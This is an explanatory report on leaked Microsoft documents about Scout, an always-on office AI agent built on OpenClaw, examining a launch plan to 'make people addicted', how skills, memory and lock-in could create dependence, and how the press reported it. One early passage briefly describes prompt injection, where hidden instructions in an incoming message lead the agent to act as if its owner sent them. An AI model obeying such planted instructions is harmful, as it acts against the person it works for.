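# What the leaked Microsoft Scout documents said about user addiction and dependence

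## What Scout is and how it grew out of an internal Microsoft pilot

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft announced Scout, an AI assistant for office work, at Build, its conference for software developers. The same day, the technology news site 404 Media published *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant*, by Jason Koebler and Emanuel Maiberg. They had seen an internal Microsoft strategy document that lays out a launch in three phases and describes a plan to "make people addicted" to Scout before adding more functions.

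### AI agents and OpenClaw

A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers questions, and the user then acts on the answers. An AI agent uses the same kind of model but can also carry out tasks, such as sending an email, booking a meeting or editing a file. Deni Ellis Béchard tried one for Scientific American's *OpenClaw* and forwarded it some voice memos he needed transcribed. The agent downloaded and installed a transcription program, transcribed the memos and put the text in a document on his desktop.

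Béchard was using OpenClaw, the software on which Microsoft built Scout. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as free, open-source code, which anyone may read, change and reuse. The user picks an existing AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, and OpenClaw lets that model run commands, handle files, and use a stored record of earlier work and the user's preferences.

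A developer who ran the software at home describes its parts in Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*. Written instructions set how the agent behaves, and a connector links the model to services such as email, Slack and a calendar. A timer lets the agent start work on its own schedule. This is probably the biggest difference from a chatbot, which does nothing until somebody types. The developer's agent sends a briefing every morning and a reminder about work tasks twice a week. Users can also add skills, which are saved instructions for repeating a particular kind of task.

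OpenClaw spread very fast. On 15 February 2026, less than three months after its first code appeared, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported that it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. Steinberger had dropped one of its earlier names, Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns. The project kept its lobster mascot, which explains most of the names in Microsoft's part of the story. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the project would move to an independent foundation.

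Companies adopted OpenClaw more slowly than hobbyists did, because an agent that can read a person's mail and run commands on their computer can also do a lot of damage. For instance, a stranger can hide instructions in an incoming message, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its owner. Microsoft's own Defender security team advised against running OpenClaw on a standard work computer, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, and chief executive Satya Nadella had compared the software to a virus only months before Microsoft adopted it.

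### What Scout does

Microsoft introduced Scout in its launch post as the first of a new category of agents, which it named Autopilots. An Autopilot stays active in the background, acts without waiting for a prompt each time and has its own identity on the company's network. (Microsoft has since given the name Autopilot to a Copilot product as well, which, as Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, announced, began reaching early-access customers on 17 November 2026.)

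Scout connects to four Microsoft 365 programs: Teams for chat and meetings, Outlook for email and calendar, and OneDrive and SharePoint for files. Users talk to it in Teams. A desktop app also gives it access to the web browser and to files and tools on the user's computer.

Most of the tasks in the launch post involve coordination. Scout can find a meeting time across several time zones, flag important meetings and prepare material for them. It can identify upcoming deadlines and block calendar time to meet them. It can also point out a stalled decision, and Microsoft says in an article on the product's history that Scout can draft a message to get the decision moving again. Semafor listed other abilities, including ordering food from Chipotle, and doubted the claim that Scout can file expenses.

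Scout's separate identity makes it visible to colleagues. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Launches AI That Works Like an Executive Assistant* (2026) reports that Scout appears in company email and calendars much as another employee would, whereas ChatGPT and Microsoft's earlier assistant, Copilot, are visible only to the person using them. Omar Shahine, the Microsoft vice president in charge of Scout, explained in Runtime's *How Microsoft took on the OpenClaw fad* that users set it up as they would a new intern, with a name and some direction about its duties.

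Scout also accumulates information about its user. According to Microsoft's launch post, it does this through Work IQ, software that uses a person's work data to build a picture of their habits and priorities. Jakob Werner, who worked on the product with Shahine, told Microsoft's in-house publication that he had designed a layered memory in which information the agent uses repeatedly stays and gains weight, while unused information fades.

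Accounts from launch week differ on how freely Scout acts. According to the launch post, sensitive actions "can" require a person to sign off. Shahine told Runtime that the user has to approve every "write" operation, meaning every step in which Scout takes action. Semafor reported him as saying that users can choose to approve actions ahead of time. These statements may describe different settings of one control. The difference matters for dependence because users who approve a whole class of actions in advance can stop looking at work they would otherwise follow step by step.

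### From a family assistant to a staff pilot

Scout grew out of Lobster, an assistant that Shahine built at home on OpenClaw in his spare time early in 2026. It runs on a dedicated Mac, and his family reaches it through iMessage. Shahine writes in *Lobster* that the assistant sorts email, keeps calendars and reminders, follows flights and reservations, and tracks parcels.

Lobster started as three agents with different levels of access. Only the one that answered Shahine could use every tool, including email, files and commands on the computer. The agent in group chats could read but not run anything, and the one for relatives' private messages could reach shared calendars and reminders. After eight weeks, according to Microsoft's history, Shahine had nine agents running around the clock.

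On 26 February, Shahine demonstrated Lobster to Microsoft's internal AI Accelerator group. GeekWire reported that by 31 March he had a new role bringing OpenClaw and personal agents to Microsoft 365. The company named the effort Project Lobster. *Press*, on Shahine's website, lists his piece about the change under the title "Lobster Got Hired".

Microsoft already had agents by then. Copilot Tasks, in preview for consumers, handled chores such as sorting email and booking travel. Copilot Cowork, which uses Anthropic's technology, took actions inside the Office programs. Shahine argued to GeekWire that neither worked for a person 24 hours a day with a view of their whole life. Neither could order food for someone stuck in back-to-back meetings, or move a call that conflicted with a family dinner. He wanted an agent for knowledge workers (people who mostly handle information in their jobs) that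 would prepare the user's day before they woke and go through their inbox while they were in meetings.

Werner had meanwhile been working on a similar idea. His ClawPilot, a desktop app inspired by OpenClaw, was meant to be secure enough for anyone at Microsoft to use. Microsoft says thousands of employees downloaded it within a couple of weeks. Werner soon joined the small team Shahine was assembling, and the two projects merged. This is probably why GeekWire described ClawPilot in early May simply as the work of Shahine's team.

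404 Media reports that the staff pilot of ClawPilot began in March, about when Shahine changed jobs. Employees outside the team tried the app and also sent in ideas and finished code. Shahine said he had never seen so many people do this for a project inside the company. The team reviewed the contributions and rejected many, including some of Shahine's, to keep the project focused on building an always-on agent for work.

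Microsoft launched the product publicly as Scout at Build on 2 June. Its instructions still tell administrators to enable a setting called "Allow Clawpilot Frontier access", and in a note on the same page Microsoft explains that Clawpilot was the internal product name. Microsoft's own pages therefore establish that the title of the strategy document 404 Media saw, "ClawPilot: Overview and Plan with Project Lobster", refers to Scout.

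### Shahine and Werner

The strategy document lists Shahine and Werner as its authors, according to 404 Media, so their standing in the company affects how much weight the plan deserves. Microsoft's *Omar Shahine posts* identifies Shahine as the Corporate Vice President who leads Scout, with more than 25 years in product leadership at the company. Shahine writes that he has worked there since 1999, and that he ran product management for OneDrive and SharePoint and then ran Word before he took on Scout. All three are among Microsoft's most widely used office products, and Scout connects to two of them.

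Werner's position is less clear. 404 Media's *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* calls both men executives. Microsoft gives Werner's title as Member of Technical Staff, which in the technology industry usually belongs to an engineer or researcher and does not by itself imply a management role. In the same article Werner speaks of "my team", so he may well have led people. Judging by his title, though, "executive" still seems too grand a word for him. It fits Shahine, and one would expect his launch plan to matter because he heads the product.

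### Who could use Scout at launch

Very few people outside Microsoft could use Scout in June 2026. The company released it as an experiment to a select group of customers in private preview and to organisations in Frontier, its early-access programme. Individuals could not sign up on their own, and office workers at Frontier organisations still needed their employer to take several steps first.

Microsoft's documentation describes two gates, both of which an administrator has to open:

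- The first is Frontier itself. The administrator enrols the organisation and switches on Frontier features, for everyone or for chosen users.
- The second covers Scout in particular. The administrator sets a policy in Intune, Microsoft's system for managing work computers, and signs a form opting the organisation in. Each user also needs a GitHub Copilot licence of the Business or Enterprise kind.

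Scout requires GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft-owned GitHub, because it bills its use of AI models to the user's GitHub account. Microsoft also required an opt-in form so that each organisation would explicitly accept that Scout can send data outside Microsoft 365 to other services that run the models, including GitHub. An employee who skipped these steps could still download and install the app, but could not sign in.

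The employer also paid for Scout. During the preview, it drew on the monthly credits that come with GitHub Copilot, at $19 a seat for Business and $39 for Enterprise, and companies could buy more, Semafor reported. Shahine would not say what Scout would cost later, but he told Runtime that it makes heavy use of expensive models, so an employee who relied on it all day could become a noticeable expense.

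In a WIRED interview quoted in McCall's *Microsoft Announces Scout, an Always-On AI Agent for Teams*, Shahine said, "Your company essentially hires your assistant." The employer decides whether Scout is available, what it can access and how long it stays, whereas people can delete a phone app designed to hook them whenever they like. Workers decide how much to use Scout, and could come to rely on it daily and then lose it because an administrator changed a setting or a manager cut a budget. If staff came to rely on Scout, the employer would also have a strong reason to keep paying for it.

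## What the leaked documents say

404 Media saw at least two internal Microsoft documents about ClawPilot, the staff version of Scout. News reports have quoted roughly 160 words from one, the strategy document, and two sentences from another, a briefing on what the agent does. No outlet has published either document in full.

### The title and the three phases

The strategy document's full title is "ClawPilot: Overview and Plan with Project Lobster". The title names both Werner's app and Shahine's larger project, so the document was probably an attempt to work out how the two would fit together.

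404 Media gives no date for the document, but user numbers suggest when it was written. According to the document, more than 1,000 employees were using ClawPilot. GeekWire reported that the app had more than 3,000 daily users inside Microsoft on 1 May 2026, up from 100 the week before. If the two counts measure the same thing, the document dates from the last days of April. The document's count may instead include everyone who had ever tried the app, in which case the document could be older. Either way, it was probably at least a month old when 404 Media reported on it, and the team could have revised the plan by then.

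The document contains a three-phase launch plan under the subheading "ClawPilot Overall Plan". 404 Media quotes a line that sums up the plan: "Three phases from addictive app to agentic platform."

This line may not come from the strategy document. 404 Media credits it only to "internal documentation". The Miami Herald's *Microsoft reveals strategy to "addict" users to new Scout AI agent* places it under the "ClawPilot Overall Plan" subheading, but that article relies on 404 Media for the document's contents and wrongly states that 404 Media had published the document itself. The placement could therefore be a guess, though a reasonable one, since the line mentions three phases and the plan has three, the first of which concerns addiction. If the placement is right, the document uses the vocabulary of addiction at least twice, once for the app and once for what it should do to people, which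 would make it harder to explain the word as a slip in a single heading.

The other half of the line, "agentic platform", is less clear. In software, a platform is a product that other products plug into or other developers build on. The Miami Herald connects the phrase to a development kit that, it reports, Microsoft announced at Build so that outside programmers could write skills for Scout. This may well be what the phrase means, but 404 Media's summary of the later phases does not mention outside programmers.

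### Phase one

404 Media reports that the first phase is headed "Make people addicted." 404 Media added "to the tool," and the instructions under the heading leave little doubt that this is correct.

The authors begin with "Continue shipping the standalone ClawPilot experience," meaning that the team should keep releasing the desktop app as a separate product while work on Microsoft 365 goes on. The word "continue" shows that phase one had already started. ClawPilot's users were then Microsoft employees, so the heading first applied to the authors' own colleagues. *In Leaked Document, Microsoft Plots How to Get People "Addicted" to Its AI* (Landymore, 2026) makes the same observation.

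The quoted sentences don't establish how far phase one was meant to extend beyond Microsoft. 404 Media describes the three phases as the launch plan for Scout, which suggests that the first phase would include outside customers too, but the phrase "standalone ClawPilot experience" fits the staff pilot better.

The next two instructions are "Pilot the UX" and "grow the user base". UX, or user experience, is how a program looks and how easy or pleasant it is to use, and piloting it means trying it on a limited group first. Almost any software team would set both goals.

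The last instruction is to "build the skill and tool ecosystem that makes people depend on it daily". Tools are functions the agent can call, such as a web browser or a calendar. An ecosystem here is a growing collection of skills and tools, often built by many people.

Of the sentences quoted from phase one, this one comes closest to explaining the heading, because it describes the collection of skills and tools as the cause of daily dependence. "Depend" is milder than the heading's "addicted", though Kotaku took "addicted" to mean that people would become dependent on Scout. Whoever wrote the document may have meant the two words as equivalents, or may have chosen the stronger one for effect. Without the heading, the instructions would look like an ordinary plan for office software, and "depend on it daily" would probably have attracted little attention.

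The description of phase one ends with the sentence "This is already happening organically." It is unclear whether "this" refers to the growth in users, the spread of skills and tools, the daily dependence, or the addiction in the heading. The nearest candidate is the dependence, mentioned at the end of the previous sentence.

"Organically" is easier to interpret because the authors also use it elsewhere. They write that ClawPilot "has organically grown into one of the most requested internal tools at Microsoft", with "no marketing, no org-wide push". So the word seems to mean that people took up the app without the company promoting it. On the most natural reading, the authors were claiming that colleagues had begun to depend on ClawPilot every day of their own accord.

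After this passage, 404 Media quotes Shahine's remark that the staff pilot showed "Daily Usage with High Retention". Retention is the share of users still using a product after a given time. 404 Media does not specify whether the quoted words appear in the strategy document.

### Phases two and three

Far less is public about the two remaining phases. 404 Media paraphrases them in one sentence, saying they involve connecting ClawPilot to other AI tools and eventually adding new features. The word "eventually" suggests that the connections are phase two and the features phase three, although 404 Media does not number them.

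Other outlets repeat this with small changes. Simons (2026), in *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI*, describes the app connecting to more AI services. IBTimes UK's *'Saying the Quiet Part Out Loud'* calls these "broader artificial intelligence networks", which sounds like a bigger project. Both articles retell 404 Media's report, so the differences come from the reporters, and the three versions count as one piece of evidence.

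The order of the phases has drawn attention because it appears to put addiction ahead of usefulness. 404 Media's opening sentence describes the plan as making people addicted before rolling out more functions, and the Miami Herald condenses this to "Build the habit first, then layer in the capabilities". The quoted text supports a weaker version of that claim, because phase one already includes building skills and tools, which give the agent more tasks it can do. The team therefore planned to make the app more useful during phase one and to add further features later. Those later features have not been publicly identified.

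The headings of the later phases are also unavailable, so it is unclear whether the language of addiction continues after phase one.

### The intended users and their tasks

The leaked documents describe ClawPilot as "a desktop personal assistant primarily built for knowledge workers". They name finance, legal, operations and HR staff, along with people in other roles, who "have never heard of OpenClaw and will never open a terminal". A terminal is a text window for typing commands to a computer.

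This matches 404 Media's account of Project Lobster, which was meant to make OpenClaw usable for nontechnical people. So the plan's main audience was very different from the hobbyists who had made OpenClaw popular. An accountant or a lawyer would use the agent like any other office program and wouldn't need to know what it was built on.

ClawPilot ran on both Mac and Windows computers. According to the authors, it "sits alongside you, learns how you work, and acts on your behalf". They list five jobs for it:

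- managing the user's calendar
- sorting the inbox by urgency
- filing expenses
- preparing meetings
- running recurring workflows, which are jobs of several steps that come round again and again.

Much of this description still applied at the public launch. The tasks Shahine described to Runtime in June again included managing a calendar, filing expenses and creating documents for upcoming meetings. The strategy document's account of what the agent would do was close to the real product, which is a reason to take the rest of the document seriously as a working plan.

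### The separate briefing

Nothing quoted from the second document concerns addiction or dependence. Its title, author and date are not public. IBTimes UK calls it an internal briefing, and 404 Media calls it another internal document about ClawPilot.

According to IBTimes UK, the briefing presents the agent as both speeding up a person's work and taking over whole tasks. The briefing states, "It is not a smarter chatbot," explaining that the agent takes actions on a real desktop "and it keeps working when you are not watching".

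This is the ordinary distinction between a chatbot and an agent, written as a sales pitch.

How much the agent could finish unwatched depends on the approval rules, and the launch-week accounts of those rules differ. Under the strict rule Shahine described to Runtime, the agent could read messages and prepare a draft while its user was at lunch, but it would have to hold the draft until the user came back. If users could give approval in advance, the agent could do more unwatched. The briefing is about ClawPilot, while Shahine was talking about Scout, so the briefing may also describe an earlier version with different controls.

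The word "addicted" comes from a launch plan, and the line about working unwatched comes from a separate document describing what the software can do. Some retellings combine the two, which can suggest that a single document plans both to addict people and to act without their knowledge, a reading the quotations do not support.

### Who wrote the strategy document

Shahine, one of the two listed authors, has his name at the top of the strategy document, 404 Media reported in a follow-up article later that week. The document also includes a note on how he and Werner produced it: "co-created turn-by-turn with AI. Human verified every sentence."

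"Turn-by-turn" presumably refers to a chat in which a person gives an AI model an instruction, the model drafts some text, and the person keeps asking for changes until the text is done. The note, as quoted, doesn't identify the model or the human who did the verifying.

If a human checked every sentence, as the note claims, that person read the heading "Make people addicted" and left it in. The heading was also hard to miss, since it is only three words long and introduces the first phase of the plan. It could be an AI model's exaggeration that nobody noticed only if the note is false.

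That assumption could be right, since people do paste in standard disclaimers without following them, and a model could have written this one too. "Verified" might also mean only that someone checked facts such as the number of users, without giving much thought to tone. Still, the note is the only public evidence of how the document was written, and it suggests that a person accepted the heading.

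The note does not show who came up with the word "addicted". Shahine or Werner could have typed it into a prompt, and the model could have copied it into the heading. One of them could have asked for something punchier than "build daily usage" and liked the result. The model could also have produced the phrase without such a request. The note fits all three possibilities equally well, and only the chat history or earlier drafts could show which happened.

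404 Media's follow-up is less careful on this point. It says in one place that Shahine wrote the document, but in another it credits Shahine, Werner and an AI writing tool. A name at the top of a plan is good evidence that the person is responsible for its contents, but weaker evidence of who wrote a particular line.

It is also unclear who else at Microsoft had read or approved the plan. Chief executive Satya Nadella told staff that he was not familiar with the document, although it lists him among ClawPilot's users.

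### Where the quotations appeared

404 Media's original article can be read without registration only as far as the phase-one heading. The rest, including the instructions under that heading and the note about AI, requires free registration. Readers who don't register see "Make people addicted" but nothing about skills, tools or daily dependence.

Landymore on 3 June and IBTimes UK on 4 June brought the instructions to a wider audience, and 404 Media quoted them in full in its follow-up, which anyone can read. But the heading spread more widely than the text that explains it. Simons and the Miami Herald, for example, quote the heading but none of the instructions.

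The table gives the main quotations and where they come from.

| Quotation | Document | Outlet |
|---|---|---|
| "ClawPilot Overall Plan" | Strategy document, subheading | 404 Media; Simons |
| "Three phases from addictive app to agentic platform" | Probably the strategy document; 404 Media names only "internal documentation" | 404 Media; Miami Herald |
| "Make people addicted" | Strategy document, phase one | 404 Media; repeated by all the others |
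| "makes people depend on it daily" | Strategy document, phase one | 404 Media; Landymore; IBTimes UK |
| "This is already happening organically" | Strategy document, phase one | 404 Media; Landymore; IBTimes UK |
| "Daily Usage with High Retention" | Not specified; 404 Media attributes it to Shahine | 404 Media; IBTimes UK; Kotaku |
| "never heard of OpenClaw and will never open a terminal" | Strategy document, product description | 404 Media; IBTimes UK |
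| "co-created turn-by-turn with AI" | Strategy document, note on authorship | 404 Media; IBTimes UK |
| "not a smarter chatbot" | Separate briefing | IBTimes UK |

The number of outlets in the last column is little indication of how reliable a quotation is, because they all depend on 404 Media's access to the documents. Some support comes from a Microsoft employee familiar with ClawPilot, who discussed the addiction language with 404 Media as something "in the document". This suggests that the employee knew the passage.

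Very little of the text is public, and the rest could change how the heading reads. It may explain what "addicted" meant, mark the word as a joke, or set limits on how far the team should go. It may equally contain more statements like the heading.

The quotations contain the words "addicted", "addictive" and "depend". Some of the best-known wording is not Microsoft's, including "habit-forming", which is IBTimes UK's description of the software and does not appear in any of the quoted text.

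## How the plan would make people depend on Scout every day

The strategy document predicted that a growing collection of skills and tools would make people depend on the agent daily. The quoted passages don't explain how that would work, but Scout's manuals and Shahine's interviews suggest a likely sequence. The table shows how much of that sequence the quoted documents state. The order of the steps is an inference, and the manuals cover Scout as Microsoft released it to customers, so ClawPilot may have lacked some of these features.

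| Step | Stated in the quoted documents | Inferred, or known only from the product |
|---|---|---|
| The user hands over a recurring task | ClawPilot "runs recurring workflows" | How a user sets one up |
| The agent stores skills and memories | It "learns how you work"; phase one calls for more skills and tools | What it stores, and where |
| The agent acts without a prompt | It "acts on your behalf"; the separate briefing adds that it works unwatched | How often it acts, and within what limits |
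| The user hands over more tasks | Only the goal of daily dependence | The step itself |
| Leaving means rebuilding everything | Nothing | The step itself |

### From one task to many

An HR manager who writes a status report every Monday can open Scout's Automations panel, type an instruction and set it to run on Mondays at 9 AM. Scout then repeats the job until she turns it off. According to Microsoft's user manual, an automation can also start when a condition becomes true.

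If she wants the report laid out in a certain way, she can write a skill, which is a short text file of instructions for Scout. Microsoft's example is almost exactly this case. Scout reviews the past week's sent emails, calendar events and completed tasks, and summarises them by project. Scout finds new skill files automatically at the start of each conversation, according to a separate Microsoft FAQ. But she would have to create a folder in a particular directory and format the top of the file correctly, which is a lot to ask of someone who "will never open a terminal".

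By August 2026 Microsoft had an easier method, Skill Recorder. *Tools Streamline Creation of Reusable Skills, Scheduled Automations for AI Agents* (Smith, 2026) describes how it works. The user does the job once while the program records the screen, including clicks, window switches and web pages. GitHub Copilot reconstructs the steps, the user corrects them, and Skill Recorder turns the result into a skill or a scheduled automation. For the accountants and lawyers the plan targeted, this probably removes the biggest obstacle to handing over a first task.

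Memory takes even less effort from the user, because Scout automatically saves what it identifies as important while the person works and keeps it for later conversations. It can also search old conversations for how the user handled a similar problem. Werner's design gives more weight to the memories a person uses most and lets the rest fade, so the store should gradually fill with what that person would miss most.

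Work IQ searches a person's email, calendar, Teams chats and documents together, so it can find, for example, what a colleague has said about a deadline anywhere in the company's systems. It also learns from use, so even someone who never writes a skill would build up information about their habits and priorities that a new agent would lack.

Scout acts without a prompt mainly through a setting called heartbeat. The user writes a standing instruction, such as sorting the inbox, and Scout carries it out every 15 minutes, 30 minutes, hour or two hours during chosen working hours. Because nobody is there to approve its actions, Scout by default skips those that would normally need approval, treats tentative appointments as firm and keeps private data out of any message it sends. It mostly checks and prepares unless the user loosens these rules.

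Users can loosen Scout's approval rules quite easily. When Scout asks permission for a sensitive action, such as sending an email, the user can approve it once, refuse, or choose "Always allow". According to Microsoft's responsible AI FAQ, "Always allow" adds that kind of action to a list Scout may perform without asking. This option may account for the conflicting descriptions of the rules in launch week. It also lets people come to rely on Scout more without giving it any new tasks, because each "Always allow" removes a point at which they would have seen what Scout was doing.

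Shahine expects people who hand over one task to go on to hand over more, but there are no published data on whether they do. He told TechCrunch's Russell Brandom that people were codifying their own work quirks "into memories and skills", and that the agent then becomes more capable and gains "more agency". Brandom (2026), in *Microsoft launches Scout, an OpenClaw-inspired personal assistant*, adds that Shahine sees most of the value in skills users develop themselves, beyond those that come with the product.

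The reasoning is plausible. Once the agent has details of the HR manager's projects, colleagues and preferred layout, she has less to explain when she asks for a second report. A run of good Monday reports also gives her a reason to trust the agent with her expenses.

Microsoft has since built some of this into the setup of Autopilot, a Copilot product. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026), the user picks from suggested goals. The agent then maps the user's commitments, collaborators and work patterns, proposes a plan and starts once the user approves. So the user no longer has to think of the first task. Quickenden's *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (2026) describes the change as a move from prompting an AI to giving it "ongoing responsibilities".

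The sequence can also stall early, because people will come to depend on Scout in this way only if it works fairly well. Microsoft warns in the responsible AI FAQ that Scout may misread broad instructions and may not finish complicated tasks with many parts, and it tells users to treat everything Scout writes as a draft. If the HR manager has to correct the report every Monday, she saves little time and has no reason to hand over anything else.

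### What it would cost to leave

Brandom compares Scout to consumer AI tools that have kept users because the more a person invests in training an assistant, "the harder it is to walk away". This is a reporter's observation, and he gives no measurements to support it.

In an invented example, a worker has 20 workflows in Scout, and each would take her 15 minutes to rebuild in a rival product. Rebuilding them all would take 20 × 15 = 300 minutes, or 5 hours. The rival would save her 5 more minutes a day than Scout does, so she would need 300 ÷ 5 = 60 working days, about twelve weeks, to recover the time she spent switching.

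Each workflow she adds to Scout makes switching take three working days longer. If she adds one a week, leaving will be harder in the autumn than in the spring, even if the rival has not changed.

Twelve weeks could be too low because the estimate leaves out memory. The new agent would also have to learn her preferences, and she would have to correct it as it learned. She would definitely lose five hours to the switch, but she can only guess at the saving. Twelve weeks could also be too high, because people accumulate automations they no longer need. If only half of hers still mattered, she would make up the time in 30 days.

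Exportable skills would change the result more than any of this, for example if the worker could copy a skill into the rival product and check in only 3 minutes that it still worked.

| Skills she can export | Time to switch | Working days to earn it back |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 20 | 5 hours | 60 |
| 10 of the 20 | 3 hours | 36 |
| All 20 | 1 hour | 12 |

Scout's skills look fairly easy to export. Each one is a plain-language text file named SKILL.md in a folder on the user's computer. OpenClaw stores its skills the same way, and UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026) describes OpenClaw's skills as compatible with the conventions of Claude Code and Cursor, two coding tools from other companies. Microsoft's *Agent Skills* presents a set of open-format skills for the company's Azure cloud service that also work in rival assistants, including Google's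 Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Those skills are separate from Scout's, but they show that Microsoft doesn't object to portable skills in general.

A copied file may still not work in a rival agent. The sample skill for the weekly report includes an instruction to read sent emails and calendar events, which a rival agent could follow only if the worker's employer gave it access to her mailbox.

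The rest of what Scout accumulates would be harder to move. Microsoft's manual gives steps for importing automations from GitHub but none for exporting them, although Scout does keep their instructions on the user's own computer. Memories are stored in the user's OneDrive, inside the employer's Microsoft account, so a worker who changed jobs would normally leave them behind. TechRadar's *'A new category of agents'* (2026) reported that users would have full control over the agent's memory, but the manual describes only viewing and deleting memories. People can ask Microsoft for a copy of their data, but another company's agent might not be able to do much with it.

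OpenClaw, by contrast, keeps its memory in ordinary text files on the owner's disk, and UN University Campus Computing Centre says it has "no vendor lock-in". Most of the lock-in in Scout would therefore come from what Microsoft added, especially Work IQ and the storage of memories in company accounts. This lock-in would mainly affect people leaving Microsoft altogether. Autopilot also connects to Work IQ, so someone who moved there from Scout would probably keep much of what the software had learned about them.

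The effort of switching to a competitor is only part of dependence. If the employer withdrew Scout without replacing it, the worker would have to do all 20 jobs by hand. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that Scout had been saving her 45 minutes a day. She would lose that time every working day and couldn't recover it by rebuilding the jobs elsewhere. This loss seems closer to the meaning of "depend on it daily" than the effort of switching, which none of the quoted passages mentions.

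### Comparison with the "Hooked" model

Nir Eyal's 2014 book *Hooked* gives software designers a well-known recipe for habit-forming products. There is no public evidence that Shahine or Werner used it, but it is a useful comparison because it describes the kind of product most people probably imagine when they read that a company wants to make them addicted.

Eyal's model is a loop with four parts:

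- A trigger prompts the person to use the product. It can be external, such as a notification, or internal, such as boredom.
- The action is the simplest thing the person can do in the hope of a reward, such as opening an app and scrolling.
- The variable reward is something the person wants but cannot predict. Some posts in a feed are dull and some are delightful, and the uncertainty keeps people looking.
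- The investment is something the person puts in, such as data, effort or a list of contacts, which makes the product better next time and helps to set off the next trigger.

Eyal's point about investment fits Scout very well. Writing a skill takes effort now and improves every later use, and an automation schedules the next use. Brandom makes essentially the same point about training an assistant.

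Triggers fit less well. An agent can prompt its user to return, as Autopilot does when it flags a purchase order that needs a decision by a deadline. But these prompts come from the person's job and would exist without the software. Internal triggers may fit better, since a worker who feels a little worried about an overflowing inbox might learn to turn to Scout at once.

The other two parts fit badly. Eyal's loop requires the person to keep doing something, but Microsoft promotes Scout as a way to keep work moving "even when your attention is elsewhere". An office assistant also gains little from unpredictable rewards, since an agent that filed expenses correctly only now and then would drive people away. People may feel some suspense about what the agent did overnight, but surely far less than they feel when checking a social media feed.

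An agent may need more attention in practice. Quickenden describes a demonstration at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2026 in which an Autopilot drafted 40 replies to Teams messages and queued them for its user to review, in effect creating a second inbox. Someone who kept checking that queue for new drafts would be closer to Eyal's loop. Scout also has an optional small window that can stay on top of other windows, which makes it easy to check.

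Still, a person could depend on Scout without habitually looking at it. They might leave it alone for days and still be in serious trouble if it stopped working. 404 Media quoted Microsoft's later assurance that it wanted to give people "more time back" rather than more screen time. Scout could easily do that and still make people depend on it.

Microsoft's pricing also gives it less reason to compete for attention. An ad-funded social network earns money while people look at it. Microsoft bills Autopilot by usage, on top of the ordinary Copilot licence, so it can earn more when customers hand over more tasks, even if they rarely open the app.

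### Whether dependence was already happening

According to the strategy document, phase one was "already happening organically". The only public evidence for this is a few usage figures from inside Microsoft.

The document gives a figure of more than 1,000 employees, while GeekWire reports more than 3,000 daily users on 1 May, up from 100 a week earlier. 404 Media quotes Shahine as mentioning "intensity of usage (chats, queries, workflows, skills)" after daily use and high retention. Microsoft reports thousands of downloads, but these do not show that anybody kept using the app.

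A thirtyfold rise in a week is remarkable, and according to the leaked documents there was no formal announcement, which partly supports the word "organically". But the app was not a secret. Shahine had posted about it several times on his blog and on LinkedIn, with screenshots, and colleagues may have been curious about a tool the chief executive was using.

The same rise makes the claim of dependence harder to believe. The two counts suggest, but don't prove, that the document dates from the last days of April. If it does, roughly nine in ten of the users it mentions had been using ClawPilot daily for only a few days. They may have been enthusiastic, but they had hardly had time to become dependent.

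If the document is older and counts everyone who had ever tried the app, more than 1,000 people had tried it when only about 100 were using it each day. That is hard to reconcile with high retention. The claim looks stronger if the document dates from May and uses an out-of-date total, or if GeekWire's figure of 100 left out some earlier users. Neither possibility can be ruled out.

"High retention" also means little because the published quotations give neither a percentage nor a period. If 100 people start using an app and 60 are still using it four weeks later, its four-week retention is 60%. Keeping 60% of users for only four days would be much less impressive.

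Intensity of use measures how much each person does with the product. Shahine's list mixes chats and queries, which somebody typed, with workflows, which may run on a timer. With Scout's heartbeat set to every 15 minutes from 9 AM to 6 PM, the agent would run 36 times a day even if its user never looked at it. It is unknown whether Microsoft counted background runs in ClawPilot. If it did, some of the "daily usage" could have come from people who had set up an automation and forgotten about it.

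Even perfect usage figures could not distinguish usefulness from dependence. Two employees who each use ClawPilot ten times a day would look identical in the usage records, even if one finds it convenient but would not mind losing it, while the other no longer keeps track of her own deadlines and would miss several in the first week without it.

To tell them apart, Microsoft would have to take the agent away for a while. For example, it could switch ClawPilot off for a random half of its users and compare how long their work took with how long it had taken before they adopted the app. Returning to their old speed would mean they had lost a useful tool, but becoming slower than that would mean they had come to depend on it in a more worrying way. Microsoft has not published such a test. The measures it lists for evaluating Scout are task completion, answer quality, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down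 ratings, and safety, none of which would detect dependence.

The pilot users were also a poor sample of the people Microsoft hoped to reach. They had chosen to try the app, so people with no interest in AI agents were mostly missing from the figures. They worked for the company that made it, and some had professional reasons to keep using it, such as learning about a technology Microsoft was investing in. Many were skilled enough to send the team their own code. The members of Shahine's team, who have no human executive assistant, used prototypes throughout the day to immerse themselves in what they were building.

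An employee who finds a bug in ClawPilot can report it to the developers or even fix it, but an HR manager at another company who has never heard of OpenClaw would more likely give up after the second bad Monday report.

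## How the press described the documents

Every published account of the strategy document is based on one article, which 404 Media posted on the afternoon of 2 June. Other outlets repeated its reporting over the following week, and several made stronger claims than the quoted text supports.

### 404 Media's report and the two employees

Koebler and Maiberg of 404 Media thought the news was that "the explicit goal of the people developing the product is to addict its users". They did not find it notable that Microsoft was building another AI tool, since every major AI company had been trying to add agents to its products after OpenClaw took off.

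This interpretation stays close to the text. "Make people addicted" states a goal, and the listed authors were developing the product. The verb "addict" is less well supported, because the instructions under the heading describe daily dependence and mention neither harm nor loss of control. The headline, "Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted'", also attributes the goal to the whole company. A vice president's plan for his own product is some evidence of what his employer wants, but none of the quoted passages shows that anyone above Shahine had approved it.

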